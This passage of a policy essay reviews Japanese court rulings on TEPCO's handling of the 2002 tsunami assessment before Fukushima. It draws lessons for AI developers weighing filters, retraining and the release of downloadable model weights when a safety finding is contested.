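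TEPCO examined countermeasures but decided not to build any immediately, and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the 2002 assessment further. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake much larger than the committee had predicted caused a tsunami that flooded the site from the east as well as the southeast. The water was up to 5.5 metres deep near the main buildings and disabled the emergency generators. Three reactors overheated and released radioactive material.

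### Would the upgrade have worked?

Evacuees sued the state because the regulator had not ordered TEPCO to protect the plant. Shareholders sued TEPCO's former executives on the company's behalf, and some of those executives also faced a criminal trial for negligence.

| Ruling | Claim | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai High Court, September 2020 | Evacuees against the state | State liable | The regulator should have acted by the end of 2006 |
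| Supreme Court, June 2022 | Same claim, on appeal | State not liable | The likely upgrade would probably have failed |
| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Shareholders against executives | Four executives liable | The assessment was credible and they delayed |
| Supreme Court, March 2025 | Criminal charges against two executives | Acquittals upheld | The assessment did not show a realistic possibility of a giant tsunami |
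| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | Shareholders' claim, on appeal | Executives not liable | The assessment was too uncertain to require immediate action |

In the 2022 case on the state's liability, the Supreme Court considered what would have happened if the regulator had acted, without deciding whether it should have. The court thought TEPCO would probably have built a seawall against the tsunami the company had calculated, since Japanese plants relied on keeping water off the site. Such a wall would have mainly protected the southeast side and would probably not have stopped the far larger flood of 2011. The Sendai court had presumed that protective measures would have worked, because the state had not shown otherwise.

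The Supreme Court judged the remedy by industry practice before 2011. That resembles the lowest step of the German ladder, even though new research had identified the danger. Justice Kanno, who agreed with the result, wrote that before the accident experts had not seriously argued for adding other protection to a seawall, and that the case for watertight equipment relied on hindsight.

The Tokyo District Court saw this differently a month later. According to The Asahi's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022), the court pointed out that TEPCO had already made some rooms at Fukushima watertight and that other operators had done the same at their plants. The two courts therefore disagreed about what TEPCO could have built, as well as about the science. The District Court's evidence shows that watertight rooms were feasible, but not that they would have survived a flood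 5.5 metres deep.

According to the industry body JAIF, the Supreme Court split 3 to 1, and high courts had ruled against the state in three of the four cases it decided that day. Even Justice Kanno thought that both TEPCO and the state had been "excessively slow" to check the assessment and consider protection. TEPCO had to compensate victims regardless of what it had known, because Japanese law makes nuclear operators strictly liable.

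### When does a contested finding oblige action?

The rulings on the executives depended on how seriously TEPCO should have taken the 2002 assessment. In 2019, the Tokyo District Court in the criminal trial doubted that the assessment was "objectively reliable", according to the campaign group CNIC's *News Watch*. The acquittals became final in 2025, according to AFP's *Acquittal of Fukushima operator ex-bosses finalised* (2025).

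The civil claim had a lower standard of proof. The District Court found the assessment scientifically credible and held that directors owed a heightened duty of care because of the potential for catastrophe, as the law professor Hamabe explains in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*. It ordered the four executives to pay TEPCO about ¥13.3 trillion ($97 billion). The High Court reversed the ruling, partly because other government bodies had not used the assessment in their disaster planning. It did not consider the predictions "pressing data" that required immediate measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The shareholders appealed to the Supreme Court.

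Hamabe prefers the District Court's view, arguing that the executives had received the warning and looked for other expert opinions that would justify delay. The best argument for the High Court is that a company cannot rebuild a power station after every disputed study, and other official bodies had not adopted this one, though their failure to adopt it does not show that the danger was small.

Doubt about a study reduces the expected harm, but for a severe accident the remaining expected harm can still justify a costly upgrade. The 20% chance covered earthquakes across the whole area, many of which might not have flooded the plant. If only one in ten would have, the chance of a flood was 2% over 30 years, or roughly 1 in 1,500 a year. If experts thought the assessment had only a 50% chance of being right, and no other source of risk counted, the chance would still be about 1 in 3,000 a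 year, more than three times the starting risk in the invented American example.

Commissioning more research was a reasonable way for TEPCO to resolve the doubt, but it did not protect the plant in the meantime. The executives could have ordered cheaper temporary measures, such as sealing the most important rooms or keeping spare generators on higher ground. Justice Kanno objected that experts did not regard watertight equipment as reliable, which is a good reason not to depend on it alone but a weaker reason to reject a modest partial measure while waiting for a better one.

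An operator should therefore respond to a contested finding in stages. It should first check quickly what the finding would mean for its own installation. TEPCO did make this check, but not until six years after the assessment. If the result would be severe, the operator should take affordable temporary measures and set a date for deciding on expensive ones. The backfit rule allows this, since the NRC can justify an interim requirement before it settles on a final one.

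### Replacing a filter, retraining a model, correcting a downloaded copy

The case for a cost test rests largely on how hard reactors are to alter. A hosted chatbot is far easier to change. Its developer can replace a filter in days and put the old one back if the new one fails. Retraining the model takes longer, costs more, and may change behaviour that worked well. If people have downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, the developer cannot recall them.

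Suppose the failure in long conversations causes $15 million in harm a year, and the developer has these options:

| Measure | Cost in the first year | Harm prevented in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Add the new filter to the hosted model | $4 million | $12 million |
| Retrain the hosted model | $20 million | $14 million |
| Retrain a downloadable model, if one user in ten installs the new version | $20 million | $1.4 million |

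These invented figures show how the form of release changes the result. The developer of the hosted model should install the filter. Retraining afterwards would prevent at most another $3 million in harm, so it would make sense only if the benefit lasted for years or carried over to the next model. A developer might still have to retrain if the harm were catastrophic and the filter could not prevent it.

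A new filter is also cheap, which weakens the excuse for waiting. While it tests the replacement, the developer can end long medical conversations early. Compared with TEPCO, it would have little reason to keep full service unchanged while researchers settled every doubt.

Retraining the downloadable model costs the same but produces a tenth of the benefit. A filter helps little because users can remove it. The developer could publish a corrected version, which may be enough for the developer to remain in control under European product law. It could also warn users, as some American states may require after a sale. Neither step protects anyone from an attacker who keeps the old copy for its weaker safety measures.

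Since later upgrades achieve so little, most of the precaution has to come before release. The German licensing rule fits this situation better than the backfit rule. If the evidence shows that a downloadable model could help cause a catastrophe, and no available measure would keep working once users have the model, the developer should not release the weights. This would deprive outside researchers of a model they could use to find weaknesses, and small organisations of one they may need to run privately. The benefits of release may outweigh ordinary harms, but they hardly outweigh a substantial risk of mass deaths.

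### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Nuclear engineers can test pumps and valves, record how often they fail, and use the results to estimate the chance of an accident. Severe accidents are too rare to measure directly, so even these estimates involve judgment. But an AI developer has much less evidence for estimating how likely a model is to help with a biological attack. It could easily make an upgrade look worthwhile or wasteful by changing one uncertain number. For common failures, the developer may have better data than nuclear engineers do, because it can run a filter on thousands of test conversations.

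Attackers also adapt to a safety measure, unlike the sea behind a seawall. When a developer replaces a filter, they start looking for a way around the new one, so the benefit may shrink within months. An AI cost test should therefore count only the protection that the upgrade is likely to provide before attackers defeat it.

Nuclear science usually changes slowly enough for a long study to remain relevant. According to Hamabe, TEPCO's executives delayed action for at least two years. If AISI's estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time for hacking tasks held for two years, models could complete tasks about 34 times as long by the end of a study that long. A developer that wanted to study a finding further would need to set a deadline of weeks or a few months and repeat its calculation when it released a more capable model.

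The NRC and the EU Code differ most in who decides how much protection is required. The NRC determines what counts as adequate protection and can impose it regardless of cost. Under the EU Code, an AI developer must also act when a risk is unacceptable, but the developer sets that level itself, subject to review by the AI Office. An independent regulator would still need to act promptly, since Japan's regulator had the power to order changes at Fukushima but did not do so in time. But a developer that chooses both the minimum level of protection and the figures in the cost test can usually find a reason to keep the old measure.
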